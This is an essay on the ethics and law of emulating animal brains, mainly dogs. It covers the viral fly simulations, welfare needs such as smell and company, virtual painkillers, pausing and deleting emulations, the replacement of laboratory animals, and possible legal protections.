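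Most of the builders were joking. Mark Unthank, a software developer, got a simulated fly to parallel park after hundreds of failed attempts. He says in Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026) that the aim was to find "the dumbest thing we can make it do". AI coding tools made such simulations easy to build. A Princeton researcher told the same reporters that people could now make one with a few simple prompts, and the developer of the Mario project wrote that an AI model had produced all of the project's code.

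Some projects included a form of punishment. Alex Wormuth, who built the Doom version, explained in a post reproduced by Gizmodo (2026) that damage to the player stimulated two of the fly's dopamine cells as a learning signal. He later gave a simulated fly 100 dollars to trade in bitcoin. According to Qubit's *Hát persze, hogy már rá is csatlakoztatták egy muslica agyát a Doomra*, a profit activated 15 reward neurons and a loss activated two neurons that respond to unpleasant stimuli. A commentator in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan wrote that people could have given the fly a virtual garden, but sent it into battle and punished it for losing.

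Qubit reports that one person felt so sorry for the flies in these harsh settings that they built a "fly heaven", where flies can wander over flowering meadows and choose from endless fruit trees.

The Doom fly is poor evidence that people would be cruel to an emulated dog, because few of those involved seem to have believed that the models could feel anything. Wormuth told Business Standard that he didn't think his fly was conscious. Mineault and Qubit both told their readers that it wasn't, and they had good reasons, since the models were crude. Shooting characters in a video game doesn't show how someone would treat a person, and both kind and callous people would have enjoyed watching a fly fail at Doom. The fly heaven is equally poor evidence that people would be kind, since one person's pity for a simulation doesn't show how most people would behave.

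The episode is better evidence about who would have access to an emulated animal. Within days of the map's release, strangers around the world were running versions of the fly for purposes that the scientists who mapped it hadn't imagined. Nelson Spruston, who runs the Janelia campus, told Business Standard that he found this exciting and fun. It probably does no harm with a fly model. But if a laboratory released an accurate dog emulation in the same way, it would not know who the dog's keepers were, and each keeper would decide privately whether the dog could feel.

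Webb is one of the few people who have written about feeling uneasy. He thinks the fly model is unlikely to be sentient, calls himself an outlier and doesn't want the experiments to stop. He eats meat and accepts animal testing, so he would find it inconsistent to object to a simulated fly. The lack of respect bothers him, because he wonders what people will do when the map comes from a cat. In a commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) asks readers to imagine copying their own cat, and then their nephew.

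Webb worries that habits formed on flies will carry over to cats. They might, but people already treat flies and cats very differently. Someone who swats a fly may still take a sick cat to the vet, and would probably notice if the animal on the screen was a copy of that cat.

Seeing apparent suffering seems to affect people a good deal, even when they know that nobody is being hurt. In 2006, Mel Slater and colleagues asked 34 volunteers to give electric shocks to a virtual woman whenever she answered a question wrongly. All 11 volunteers who communicated with her only by text gave every shock. Of the 23 who could see and hear her protest, 6 stopped early. If people react to emulated dogs in a similar way, a dog with a face and a whimper may get more sympathy than one that appears only as a row of results, although both might feel the same.

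People would probably disagree about how to treat an emulated dog, as players of the 1996 computer game *Creatures* did about its norns. Norns were furry animals that players raised, each controlled by an artificial neural network of about 1,000 neurons. Players could tickle a norn to reward it or slap it to punish it. One player ran a website about torturing norns, which infuriated other players, some of whom offered to nurse the damaged animals back to health. Norns were not copies of real animals, and there was little reason to think they felt anything. People would have a much better reason to protect an accurate emulation of a dog, but it might also attract people who wanted to hurt an animal without anyone else seeing.

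Keepers who find it convenient to believe that emulated animals feel nothing may be a greater danger to them than keepers who are deliberately cruel. Brock Bastian and colleagues found in 2012 that meat eaters credited a cow or a sheep with less of a mind if they had just read that it would be killed for food than if they had read that it would be moved to another field. A company that needed emulated dogs for painful experiments would have a similar motive to decide that the dogs felt nothing. Even if its staff were devoted to their own dogs, that would be weak evidence of how they would treat the emulated ones.

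## What may be done to an emulated animal once it is running?

Most decisions about a running emulation of a dog would be small and practical, such as what the dog can smell or whether to stop the computer overnight. If the dog can feel, some of these decisions would matter to it a great deal. We can assume for now that it is a good copy and feels what the source animal would have felt.

### A body, a nose and company

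British law requires owners to give their pets suitable surroundings, a suitable diet, room for normal behaviour, the right company, and protection from pain and disease. An emulated dog can't starve or catch distemper, but it would have much the same needs, and somebody would have to program a way to meet each one.

An emulated animal would first need a body. A brain builds its picture of the world from its senses and wouldn't work properly without them, as Gizmodo notes. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) lists virtual bodies for worms, flies, zebrafish, mice, rats, macaques and humans, though some cover only one limb. To make a virtual body move realistically, researchers film the real animal, track its posture with software and adjust the virtual body until the two match. The same method should work for a dog.

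Signals from inside the body are harder to get right. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) include hormones and other body-wide chemical signals, along with light and sound, among the things an emulation must receive. They add that connecting brain models to interactive surroundings is still not standard practice. A living dog stops eating partly because its stomach stretches and its gut releases hormones. If eating virtual food didn't produce those signals, the emulated dog could stay hungry however much it ate.

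A programming mistake could make an emulated dog feel that it was suffocating for as long as the software ran. Cells in the brainstem monitor carbon dioxide, and in people a high level causes a feeling of suffocation and often panic. The dog might feel the same if a programmer set its simulated carbon dioxide level too high.

People designing a virtual garden would probably make it look good but leave out smells, which could be a serious loss for a dog. In 2019 Charlotte Duranton and Alexandra Horowitz had 20 pet dogs practise either searching for food by smell or walking to heel. Before and after two weeks of practice, they timed how quickly each dog approached a bowl placed between a spot that always had food and one that never did. The dogs that had practised searching became quicker to approach the bowl, and the others didn't. The researchers took this as a sign of optimism. The study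 was small, but it suggests that using its nose improves a dog's mood.

The best company for an emulated dog may be a person. David Tuber and colleagues found in 1996 that kennel dogs' stress hormones rose in an unfamiliar room when the dogs were alone or with a kennel mate, but not when they were with a human caretaker they knew. An emulated dog would also wake in an unfamiliar place, perhaps as if from an anaesthetic, without knowing why everything had changed. If the source animal was a pet, every copy might look for the same owner. An emulation of an animal with fewer attachments would be easier to care for. The keeper could also provide a virtual owner with the right voice and smell, if the dog accepted it.

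Scientists have a selfish reason to simulate an animal's body and surroundings well. The science magazine Undark (2020) reports that housing often distorts the results of mouse studies, and that even slight changes in room temperature can stress the animals enough to affect an experiment. A drug trial on an emulated dog that was bored and short of breath would mostly measure the effects of a bad simulation. Sandberg has worried that virtual worlds like the online game *Second Life* might be too boring.

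The keeper could check an emulated dog's welfare by comparing its behaviour with that of living dogs. Pacing and spinning are common signs that a kennelled dog isn't coping, and an emulated dog that wasn't coping would probably show them too. Letting it choose between two virtual gardens would show which it preferred, but not whether either was good enough.

### Taking the pain out

Sandberg told Live Science that avoiding pain might mean giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving pain systems out of the simulation. He said in Ars Technica that virtual painkillers could be "way better than real painkillers", because a modeller can leave out the signals that correspond to pain. Real morphine also slows breathing and causes constipation because it acts on receptors in many parts of the body, whereas a modeller could change only the cells that carry pain signals.

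A modeller could spare an emulated animal pain by intervening at different points, some more drastic than others. The nerve endings that detect damage are mostly inactive in a healthy paw, so a virtual paw that never sent a damage signal would feel normal, and the brain model could stay unchanged. Virtual morphine would act further along, on the cells that relay pain to the brain. The most drastic option is to remove whatever makes pain unpleasant inside the brain. Patients on morphine sometimes say that the pain is still there but no longer bothers them, so the sensation can probably occur without the unpleasantness.

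Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, warn that disabling an emulation's pain centre would probably harm it by impairing its ability to function. Pain helps people avoid injury. In 2006, James Cox and colleagues described a boy in northern Pakistan who couldn't feel pain and who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals for an audience. He died at about fourteen after jumping off a roof. An emulated dog that couldn't feel pain would be safer in a virtual garden, where programmers could leave out injuries such as broken legs, than in a robot body, where it might wreck its own joints.

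Removing an emulated animal's pain does not remove its fear, nausea, loneliness or boredom. A dog that feels no pain can still howl all night because it is alone.

A similar debate about farm animals began well before anyone could emulate a fly. In 2009 the philosopher Adam Shriver argued that if people won't give up factory farming, they should at least engineer livestock that suffer less. He pointed to mice lacking certain genes, which still reacted to sudden pain but seemed much less troubled by lasting pain. The year before, the philosopher Paul Thompson had discussed blind hens, which seem to cope better in crowded sheds, partly because they peck one another less. Yet most people dislike the idea of breeding hens to be blind, even if the hens would suffer less. The objection is that farmers should improve the sheds rather than alter the animals to suit them.

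If an emulated dog hated its empty virtual room, engineers could build it a garden, or they could edit the dog until it liked the room. Bradley and Saad discuss a more extreme case of shaping a mind's desires, which Schwitzgebel and Garza invented. Sun Probe is a conscious spacecraft designed to have a joyful desire to plunge into the Sun and send back data. This seems wrong partly because Sun Probe might never get the chance to reflect on its values and change them. That objection doesn't apply to an emulated dog, because no dog does this, edited or not.

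The edited dog loses a life of sniffing, playing and following people about. A hedonist will say it loses nothing if the engineers supply as much pleasure in some other way. People who think a good life for a dog includes doing the things dogs do will disagree, and their view better explains the case of the blind hens.

Shriver's argument is strongest where the suffering will happen anyway. A geneticist can't stop people buying cheap chicken, so making chickens suffer less may be the best thing the geneticist can do. The keeper of an emulated dog usually can't make this argument, because the person who could edit the dog to tolerate an empty room is the one who put it there. Painkillers during a necessary operation are easier to defend, because they don't change what the dog wants and the dog would choose them if it could.

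An engineer might also remove the signs of an emulated dog's pain, such as its whimper, without removing the pain. Bradley and Saad point out that a company has a motive to prevent the appearance of suffering, which is different from a motive to prevent suffering. Before trusting any such edit, somebody should check that activity in the dog's pain pathways has really changed, and that the dog no longer seeks out virtual morphine when it is hurt.

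### Pausing, restoring and deleting

When a living dog dies, its experience stops for good and its brain is destroyed. In an emulated dog, one can happen without the other. Live Science quotes Sandberg's view that death always involves experience and identity stopping irreversibly, but that emulations could have "partial deaths that do not seem as bad".

Pausing is the mildest case. The computer stops updating the neurons and later continues from the same numbers, so the dog feels nothing in between and may not notice a gap. A pause is therefore more like dreamless sleep than death, and it is gentler than sleep in one way, since the dog doesn't get drowsy first. Any harm comes from what changes during the pause. After three years, for example, the dog might find that its favourite visitor had left the laboratory. If nobody ever resumes the emulation, the dog loses as much as it would have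 if it had been deleted.

Restoring an emulated animal from a backup makes it unclear whether an animal has died. Suppose an emulated dog runs from Monday to Friday, and on Friday evening the keeper deletes it and starts Monday's file. A dog wakes up that remembers everything except the last four days. Now suppose the keeper had started Monday's file a minute before deleting Friday's dog. For that minute there would have been two dogs, and one of them would then have died. It is hard to believe that the order of two commands decides whether a dog has died. Parfit's approach, which asks how much of Friday's dog carries on, is more useful here. Nearly all of it does, though much less would if the backup were five years old.

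An opinion piece in MercatorNet asks whether a deleted emulated being is dead if identical copies of the software remain. If two copies of a dog have lived apart for a year, deleting one ends that dog's experience, and the other has none of its memories from that year. If the copies have stayed exactly alike, the answer depends on whether identical copies count separately.

Keeping copies exactly alike would take deliberate effort. *Replication Ethics* (2017) compares running one emulated community many times with running many different communities. In its hypothetical, every run of the same community draws its random events from a single stored list. A laboratory could use the same method to keep copies of a dog identical. Someone who thinks that the hundredth identical life adds nothing would then see no loss in stopping it if the other 99 carried on.

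| What the keeper does | Does an experience stop for good? | What a dog with ten good years ahead loses |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses it overnight | No | Nothing |
| Pauses it and never resumes it | Yes, though nobody knows this at the time | Ten years |
| Restores yesterday's backup | Partly | A day's memories |
| Deletes one of two copies that have lived apart | Yes, for that copy | Ten years |
| Deletes every copy | Yes | Ten years |

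The last column depends on Thomas Nagel's 1970 view that death is bad because of the good things it takes away. On this view, deleting a contented emulated dog harms it, and may harm it more than death harms a living dog, because an emulated dog need not age and so may have more good life to lose. McMahan would count the loss as smaller, though not zero, because a dog today has only weak psychological links to itself ten years from now.

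How much an emulated dog loses by being deleted depends on what would have happened to it otherwise. But a company that deletes the dog today can't count the loss as only a week just because it had planned to switch off the server next week, since that shutdown is also the company's decision.

Other philosophers think death is bad only for beings with plans. Ruth Cigman argued in 1981 that death can't be a misfortune for animals, because they lack what Bernard Williams called categorical desires. These are desires that give someone a reason to go on living, such as wanting to finish a novel or see a child grow up. Thirst gives a dog a reason to drink if it is alive, but not a reason to stay alive. If Cigman is right, a keeper who painlessly deletes a happy dog doesn't harm it, whether or not there is a backup.

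It makes more sense to treat deletion as a real harm to an emulated dog than to assume that the dog has nothing to lose by dying, though the harm is probably smaller than that of killing a person who had plans. We already treat sick dogs as having something to lose. A vet may give a young dog a hip operation that causes weeks of pain, because the dog will then have years of comfortable running. If the dog had nothing to lose by dying, the vet ought to prefer a painless injection, which would spare it those weeks. Almost nobody believes this about a dog that could recover.

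Deleting an emulated animal can still be right, but a keeper could also stop its suffering at once by pausing it until it can be repaired. Vets kill dogs in incurable pain because they have no other way to stop the pain.

Pausing looks better unless the file might fall into the wrong hands. Say that engineers have a 20 per cent chance of repairing the dog and giving it a life worth +100, but there is a 2 per cent chance that a thief will run the damaged version for years, at −2,000. The expected value of keeping the file is

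0.20 × 100 − 0.02 × 2,000 = 20 − 40 = −20,

so deletion would be kinder. With better security the answer would change, which gives the keeper a reason to improve the security before deciding.

### Ten wrongs done to Emma

Bradley and Saad describe an imaginary human emulation called Emma, whom a company builds in 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To make her safe and useful before selling her, the company puts her through faked escapes, erases her memory, and induces fear when she thinks the wrong thoughts. She experiences this as lasting millions of years. Bradley and Saad identify ten ways this wrongs her. Their list is about a being with human abilities, so the table extends it to a faithful emulation of a dog.

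| Wrong done to Emma | Could a dog suffer it? |
|---|---|
| Creation | Yes, if its maker expects to harm it for the maker's own ends |
| Destruction | Yes, if lost future goods count |
| Infliction of suffering | Yes |
| Deception | Only through how it makes the dog feel |
| Brainwashing | Partly, if engineers edit its temperament |
| Surveillance | No |
| Exploitation | Partly, through overwork |
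| Confinement | Yes, if the space is too small or dull |
| Stunting | Yes, if it loses abilities it enjoys using |
| Disenfranchisement | No, on most views |

Surveillance is the clearest difference between Emma and a dog. Emma would mind if she learned that the company had read her thoughts for years. A dog has no such concern, and constant monitoring might be its best protection. Disenfranchisement matters to Emma because she could take part in the decisions that shape her life. Donaldson and Kymlicka would want a dog to have some say too, through what it chooses and avoids, since it can't vote.

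Deception can hurt a dog without insulting it. A recording of its owner's voice might calm it during an examination, which is hard to fault. It would be cruel to play the same recording every hour to a dog that ran to the door each time and found nobody there.

Bradley and Saad think that an innocent human prisoner is wronged however much freedom the prison allows. We don't think this about a dog in a fenced garden. The dog only needs enough room and enough to do, so a virtual world that provides both could completely remove the wrong of confining an emulated dog, though it couldn't do this for Emma.

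Brainwashing is harder to judge, because ordinary dog training also changes what a dog wants. But training works through the dog's experiences, and it has limits. A trainer can teach a terrier to leave the cat alone but will struggle to make it fond of thunderstorms. An engineer who can edit the brain directly may not face such limits. Gentle editing to cure a phobia seems as acceptable as patient training, and better than months of fear. But editing a dog to adore an owner who neglects it raises the same problem as the blind hens.

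Bradley and Saad doubt that Emma could give informed consent, because the company has deceived her so thoroughly and shaped the attitudes that would lead her to consent. A dog can't give informed consent to anything. Pet owners instead ask whether an injection or a bath is for the dog's own good, and the keeper of an emulated dog could ask the same about most edits and restarts. Experiments usually aren't for the dog's own good, so they need another justification.

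Bradley and Saad accept that pleasure in an emulated dog's life might partly make up for harm done to it, but they quote Schwitzgebel's reply that you can't excuse punching a colleague by pointing out that you once supported her pay rise. They add that pleasure in one life can't offset harm in another. This matters for software because it can be copied. If a laboratory copies a happy emulated dog, runs the copy through an hour of painful tests and then deletes it, the original's continued happiness does nothing for the copy.

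They also warn of "alien harms", which humans could neither undergo nor imagine. Emma is at particular risk because her long training makes her brain very different from any normal human brain. A faithful copy of a dog should be at less risk, although every edit to the copy or fault in its virtual body would increase the risk.

### Emulated dogs in place of living ones

IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), a summary of a talk by Sandberg, describes a perfect copy of an animal in a computer as "the ideal lab animal". Bostrom mentions that researchers in Britain must follow a principle of replacement, which means preferring methods that don't use animals. If an emulated dog can feel, using one is arguably not a replacement, because it moves the experiment from one animal to another.

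The US Department of Agriculture counted about 58,500 dogs and 18,300 cats in American research in 2019, the last year before the pandemic. In Great Britain, the Home Office recorded about 2,600 procedures on dogs in 2024, down from about 3,700 in 2023, and far fewer on cats. The British figures count procedures, and one animal can undergo several, so they aren't directly comparable with the American ones. Bailey puts the number of dogs in harmful experiments worldwide at more than 200,000 a year, but that figure comes from a campaign group, and many countries publish no count.

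Emulation could replace only some experiments on dogs. Many of the dogs are used to test the safety of new medicines. They receive a drug for weeks or months, and pathologists then examine their organs for damage. A brain emulation has no liver to examine. Programmers could add a simulated one, but they could then test the drug on the simulated liver alone, with no reason to attach it to a brain that might suffer. Emulated dogs would be most useful for research on the brain and behaviour, where it also matters most whether they can feel.

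In a different talk, reported by Gizmodo, Sandberg said that laboratories can't replace animal tests with simulations until the simulations are accurate, and that making them accurate will probably require tests on living animals. According to Inverse, he expects researchers to first try emulating animals with well-understood nervous systems, such as pond snails and fruit flies, before moving on to mice.

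Zanichelli and colleagues explain that one scan wouldn't be enough, because researchers must also record activity in living brains to fill in what the wiring doesn't show and to test the finished model. They often have to switch neurons on and off as well, to see what changes. No method can yet capture every spike from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, so a dog project would have to combine partial recordings from many dogs. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend first studying worms, young zebrafish and flies to learn which biological details matter, which should reduce the number of mammals researchers need later.

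Suppose developing an emulated dog uses 2,000 living dogs, and the finished emulation would replace experiments on 500 dogs a year for ten years, or 5,000 dogs in total. If the emulation feels nothing, the project breaks even after four years and spares 3,000 dogs overall.

Now suppose that the emulation might feel as the original did. Let each living dog used, in development or afterwards, suffer one unit, and let *p* be the chance that an emulated dog feels. If *n* is the number of emulated experiments, the expected suffering with emulation is

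2,000 + *p* × *n*,

compared with 5,000 units without it.

| Chance that the emulation feels | 5,000 emulated experiments | 50,000 emulated experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 2,500 | 7,000 |
| 50% | 4,500 | 27,000 |
| 100% | 7,000 | 52,000 |

If each living dog is replaced by one emulated experiment, the project reduces expected suffering as long as *p*, the probability that the emulation feels, is below 60 per cent. If the emulation certainly feels, the project increases suffering, because 2,000 dogs suffered to build it and its copies suffer in place of the dogs they replace. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to give Emma at least a 50 per cent chance of being conscious. If an emulated dog had a 50 per cent chance, the project would reduce expected suffering by only a tenth.

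In the right-hand column, where the laboratory runs ten times as many experiments, the project reduces expected suffering only if *p* is below 6 per cent. Software experiments are easy to repeat, so a laboratory that once tested five doses on living dogs might test fifty on copies. A laboratory could therefore stop experimenting on living dogs and still cause more suffering than before.

Virtual painkillers could make the project defensible. If they removed nine-tenths of the emulated dogs' suffering, 50,000 experiments with a 10 per cent chance that the dogs can feel would add 500 units of expected suffering instead of 5,000, reducing the total from 7,000 to 2,500. But the painkillers would spoil some experiments, especially those on pain itself.

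These totals leave out the harm of death and assume that the project succeeds. The 2,000 dogs suffer and die at the start, even if the project never produces a useful emulation. If the chance of success is one half, the expected number of dogs spared falls from 5,000 to 2,500, so the expected net gain is 500 dogs even if emulations feel nothing.

The totals also hold only if nothing else would have replaced those experiments. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration published a plan to make animal studies the exception in drug safety testing within three to five years. It wants companies to use computer models of toxicity and laboratory-grown human tissue instead, starting with antibody drugs, which companies test more often on monkeys than on dogs. A program that predicts liver damage is far less likely to suffer than an emulated dog. Brain research may be slower to change, but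 if simpler methods replaced three-fifths of the experiments in the example, emulation could spare only the other 2,000 dogs, as many as were used to build it.

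## Which laws and institutions could protect an emulated animal?

An emulated dog would have almost no legal protection today, because the laws that protect laboratory animals and pets define an animal by its biology. The main such law in the United States, the Animal Welfare Act of 1966, covers "any live or dead dog, cat, monkey", several other named mammals and any "other warm-blooded animal" that the Secretary of Agriculture decides people are using for research, for exhibition or as a pet. The word "other" implies that every animal on the list has warm blood, which would exclude an emulated dog. A lawyer could argue that an emulated dog is still a dog, and that the word "dead" shows a dog needn't be alive to be covered, but "dead dog" naturally means a carcass.

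An emulated mouse would have an even weaker claim to protection, because since 2002 the Act has expressly excluded rats, mice and birds bred for research. This exclusion matters because a mouse is likely to be the first mammal anyone emulates.

The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) covers live vertebrates and live cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid. Software isn't alive in any ordinary sense, so the directive wouldn't cover an emulated dog. It could even make things worse for emulated dogs, because it aims to let scientists use live animals only when no other method is available. If emulated dogs gave good enough results, laboratories might have to use them as a "non-animal" method, and the directive's limits on severe, long-lasting pain wouldn't apply.

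Britain's *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* covers living vertebrates and cephalopods. An animal counts as living until its circulation stops permanently or its brain is destroyed. A dog scanned for emulation would therefore be protected until the scan destroyed its brain, but its emulation would not be. Ministers can extend the Act by order, but only to invertebrates. The Act defines an invertebrate as any animal that isn't a vertebrate, so a minister might try to add an emulated dog on the ground that it belongs to no biological group, but a court would probably rule that a program isn't an animal.

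The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 recognises vertebrates, cephalopods and decapod crustaceans, such as crabs and lobsters, as sentient. Its definition omits the word "living", but vertebrates are still a biological group. Even if a court included an emulated dog, the dog would gain little, because the Act set up a committee to report on whether ministers have properly considered animal welfare when making policy, but doesn't forbid anyone to hurt an animal. The Animal Welfare Act 2006, which makes British owners look after their pets, covers only vertebrates unless ministers add invertebrates.

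Lawmakers sometimes add animals to these lists. The European Union included cephalopods because of evidence that they can feel pain. Britain protected the common octopus in 1993 and all other cephalopods in 2013, according to Understanding Animal Research's *Octopus*. But the lists can lag years behind the evidence. In 2021 a review for the British government found strong evidence that crabs and lobsters are sentient. In January 2026 the Animal Sentience Committee's *Welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of ‘animals’* noted that the 1986 Act still excludes them, so scientists can carry out painful procedures on them without a licence.

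The committee wants one definition of "animal" across all animal laws and a clear process for reviewing new evidence of sentience. The review process would help an emulated dog more than the definition would, because the committee's preferred definition is another list of biological groups. Parliament could instead protect any running emulation of a protected animal, but it would then have to decide how accurate the emulation must be.

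### States that deny personhood to AI

Some American states have started to legislate in the opposite direction. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts twelve states where legislators have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI legal personhood, declare that it can't be conscious, or do something related. It lists four as passed, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, published in The Regulatory Review in June 2026, still listed Tennessee's bill as pending.

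A legal person can own property, make contracts and sue. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2022) denies legal personhood to "artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects", along with parts of the environment. Utah's law also mentions plants and the weather, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes both laws as reactions to campaigns to extend personhood to animals, nature and sentient AI.

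Idaho's law denying personhood to AIs, animals and objects would apply to an emulated dog whichever of these a judge called it. Idaho could still make it a crime to torture an emulated dog, since living dogs aren't legal persons there either and torturing them is a crime.

A law declaring that AI can't feel would be more harmful. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI as software or machines that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions, including learning or problem solving". An emulated dog could learn to open a gate, but lawyers could dispute whether such learning was humanlike. If the bill became law and covered the dog, Ohio's courts would have to treat the dog as unable to feel, regardless of the activity in its simulated nerves. The bill was still in a House committee in March 2026. Missouri legislators have proposed declaring AI systems non-sentient for all purposes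 under state law.

The Regulatory Review reports that none of these laws and bills expires or requires a review of the science. It suggests a ten-year limit, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed. A legislature can repeal its own law or make an exception for emulated animals, but without a deadline it may never do so.

### Licences, committees and inspectors

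Chomanski thinks protecting dependent emulations is mainly a job for institutions, which have to work even when the people running them are selfish or ignorant. Someone would have to vet the makers of emulations, monitor what they do and punish abuse. He doubts that the usual ways of doing these things would work.

Vetting could take the form of a licence, like the parental licence that the philosopher Hugh LaFollette proposed in 1980. Another philosopher, Christopher Freiman, objects that politics would often determine who was judged fit to be a parent, regardless of the evidence. Chomanski expects the same problem if making emulations brings money or prestige. He admits that nobody can test this on parents, because parental licensing is only a proposal.

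Britain does, however, license animal experiments. Bostrom explains that every project, researcher and establishment needs its own licence, and that each project must pass a cost-benefit assessment. He suggests that something like the "Three Rs" of animal research might guide work on digital creatures. The Three Rs are replacing animals, reducing the number used, and refining procedures so that they hurt less. For emulations, reduction would have to mean limiting copies and running time.

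Regulators could license the scan more easily than the emulation. Scanning a dog's brain would take costly microscopes and a large staff, but the finished emulation would be a file that anyone with enough computing power could run. Laboratories usually preserve a brain by pumping chemicals through the blood vessels of an anaesthetised animal, a procedure that already needs a licence in Britain. The officials who decide whether a laboratory may kill the source dog could also ask what the laboratory planned to do with the emulation.

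On monitoring and punishment, Chomanski looks at child protection and cites research that found no effect of official investigations on children's wellbeing. Newer evidence is more mixed. In 2022 Max Gross and Jason Baron published a study of children in Michigan whose cases went more or less at random to stricter or more lenient investigators. Those who entered foster care because their investigator was strict were later safer and did better at school. A similar 2007 study by Joseph Doyle in Illinois found that children in borderline cases, especially older ones, tended to do better if they stayed at home. Intervention can evidently help, but that depends on where the child goes next, and an inspector who seized an emulated dog would likewise need somewhere better to run it.

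Chomanski considers using institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on people, to provide the oversight that Basl finds lacking. But he notes that researchers have no workable way to measure how well these boards protect research subjects. The US Government Accountability Office raised the same problem in January 2023. It found that federal agencies inspected few boards, and it recommended that the agencies examine how to measure the boards' effectiveness.

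A closer comparison for an emulated dog is the animal care committee that American research institutions must have. Scott Plous and Harold Herzog had committees at 50 institutions review research proposals that another committee had already judged. In the results, published in 2001, the two committees agreed no more often than chance would predict. Committees with no experience of emulations are unlikely to judge proposals more consistently.

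Extending the Animal Welfare Act to emulations would have weaknesses too. Chomanski cites scholars who think the government under-enforces the Act, and one who thinks it harms animals. Bryant, in *What If Animals Are Moral Agents?*, also notes that the Department of Agriculture can't regulate how scientists design their research, and that a researcher can withhold pain relief by stating in writing that the work requires withholding it.

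A recent case involving dogs shows how slow enforcement can be and what it can achieve. Envigo bred beagles for laboratories at a site in Virginia. From July 2021, inspectors cited the company more than 60 times, often for serious violations, but it stayed in business. The Justice Department sued in May 2022, and Envigo gave up about 4,000 dogs. In 2024 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay more than 35 million dollars.

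Chomanski's evidence is a good reason not to rely on licences or inspectors alone, but it doesn't show that animals would be better off without them. The beagles waited far too long for help, and they might have waited longer without the Act and its inspectors.

### Protection for sale

Chomanski is more hopeful about competition. An emulated human could earn a living and pay a company to protect it, then switch to a rival if the service was poor. The companies would have a reason to look for badly treated emulations, since each one would be a potential customer. They might monitor energy use to find secret laboratories. Emulations could also choose their citizenship, and governments would then compete for their taxes by treating them well.

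This scheme requires someone to make keepers let their emulations leave. A keeper who controlled an emulated woman's wages and messages could stop her from hiring anyone. She could still compare the companies and ask for help if she managed to reach them.

Chomanski accepts that a dog can't do any of this. It can't earn money, sign a contract or show which security firm it trusts, though it can show which of two gardens it likes.

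A law might require the maker of an emulated dog to put money into a trust, and let the trustee hire a protection company on the dog's behalf and replace it if it did badly. American states already let owners leave money in trust for a pet. The hotel owner Leona Helmsley left $12 million to her Maltese, Trouble, in 2007, although a judge later cut this to $2 million. But the companies would compete to please the trustee, who might be as careless as any other keeper.

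### Suing on the dog's behalf

Chomanski proposes instead that outsiders be allowed to sue over an abused emulation and keep part of any damages. The risk of a lawsuit would discourage keepers from abusing their animals, and the possible reward would give other people a reason to look for abuse.

Courts have so far refused to let animals bring such cases themselves. Bryant describes a horse called Justice, whose owner had starved him and left him without shelter. A court convicted the owner of cruelty and made her pay for his care up to the hearing, but he needed special care for life. The Animal Legal Defense Fund sued in his name for the cost of his later care, and Oregon's courts ruled that a horse can't sue. In 2022 New York's highest court rejected a petition to move Happy, an elephant who lived alone at the Bronx Zoo, to a sanctuary. Her lawyers had used habeas corpus, a procedure for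 challenging unlawful detention, but the judges held that it wasn't available to an animal.

In 2011 a macaque in Indonesia took pictures of itself with the photographer David Slater's camera. The campaign group PETA later sued Slater in the monkey's name, claiming he had infringed the monkey's copyright. A federal appeals court decided in 2018 that the US Constitution doesn't prevent an animal from bringing a case, but that the Copyright Act gives animals no right to sue. The judges also criticised PETA, which had reached its own settlement with Slater and then tried to drop the appeal.

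Chomanski's plan avoids some of this, because the person suing would be human. But people who sue in American federal courts normally have to show that they have suffered a concrete injury themselves, and being upset about a dog isn't enough. Bryant notes that Congress could expressly let citizens sue under the Animal Welfare Act but hasn't done so.

Congress could copy the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company that has cheated the government and keep up to 30 per cent of the money recovered. The Supreme Court accepted in 2000 that these people can sue because the government has, in effect, given them part of its own claim. A similar law could make abuse of an emulated dog an offence, with a fine payable to the government and a share for the person who sues. The rest could pay for the dog's care.

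North Carolina already has a law somewhat like Chomanski's plan. Anyone there can ask a court to stop cruelty to an animal, even if the cruelty hasn't affected them. The Animal Legal Defense Fund used this law to win custody of more than 300 dogs from a couple who kept them in terrible conditions. This is encouraging because the charity sued without the promise of a reward. But the law applies only to living animals and exempts lawful biomedical research, so it wouldn't help an emulated dog in a laboratory.

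Outsiders would also struggle to find the abuse. Say that a successful lawsuit brings in 100,000 dollars, of which the outsider keeps 30,000, and that investigating a laboratory costs 3,000. Looking is profitable only if the chance of finding abuse and proving it is above

3,000 / 30,000 = 10 per cent.

If fewer than one laboratory in ten mistreats its dogs, people seeking a profit won't investigate, and the few abused dogs will have to rely on charities. Investigating a private server could also cost far more than 3,000 dollars, because no neighbour can hear the dog.

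Chomanski recognises that the reward could backfire, because people hoping to sue would benefit if emulated animals suffered. If damages rose by 10,000 dollars for each week of abuse, someone with a 30 per cent share would earn another 3,000 dollars by keeping quiet for another week. A hacker might hurt the dog and blame its keeper. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to keep quiet by setting a fixed reward and cutting it if the person delayed reporting.

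He suggests that liability insurers could limit these temptations among the makers of emulations. An insurer that had to pay the damages would want to inspect the laboratory and expose false claims, and it could charge more for risky experiments. But it would save as much when abuse went undiscovered as when no abuse happened. A fully insured keeper would also have less to fear from a lawsuit, unless the policy excluded deliberate cruelty.

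Chomanski also worries about a "race to the bottom", in which governments attract research by narrowing what counts as abuse, and he isn't sure how to solve this. Research on living animals already moves between countries. In 2020 the neuroscientist Nikos Logothetis announced that he was leaving Germany for Shanghai, after years of protests over his experiments on monkeys. A company could send an emulated dog abroad over the internet in an afternoon, far more quickly and cheaply than a monkey laboratory can move.

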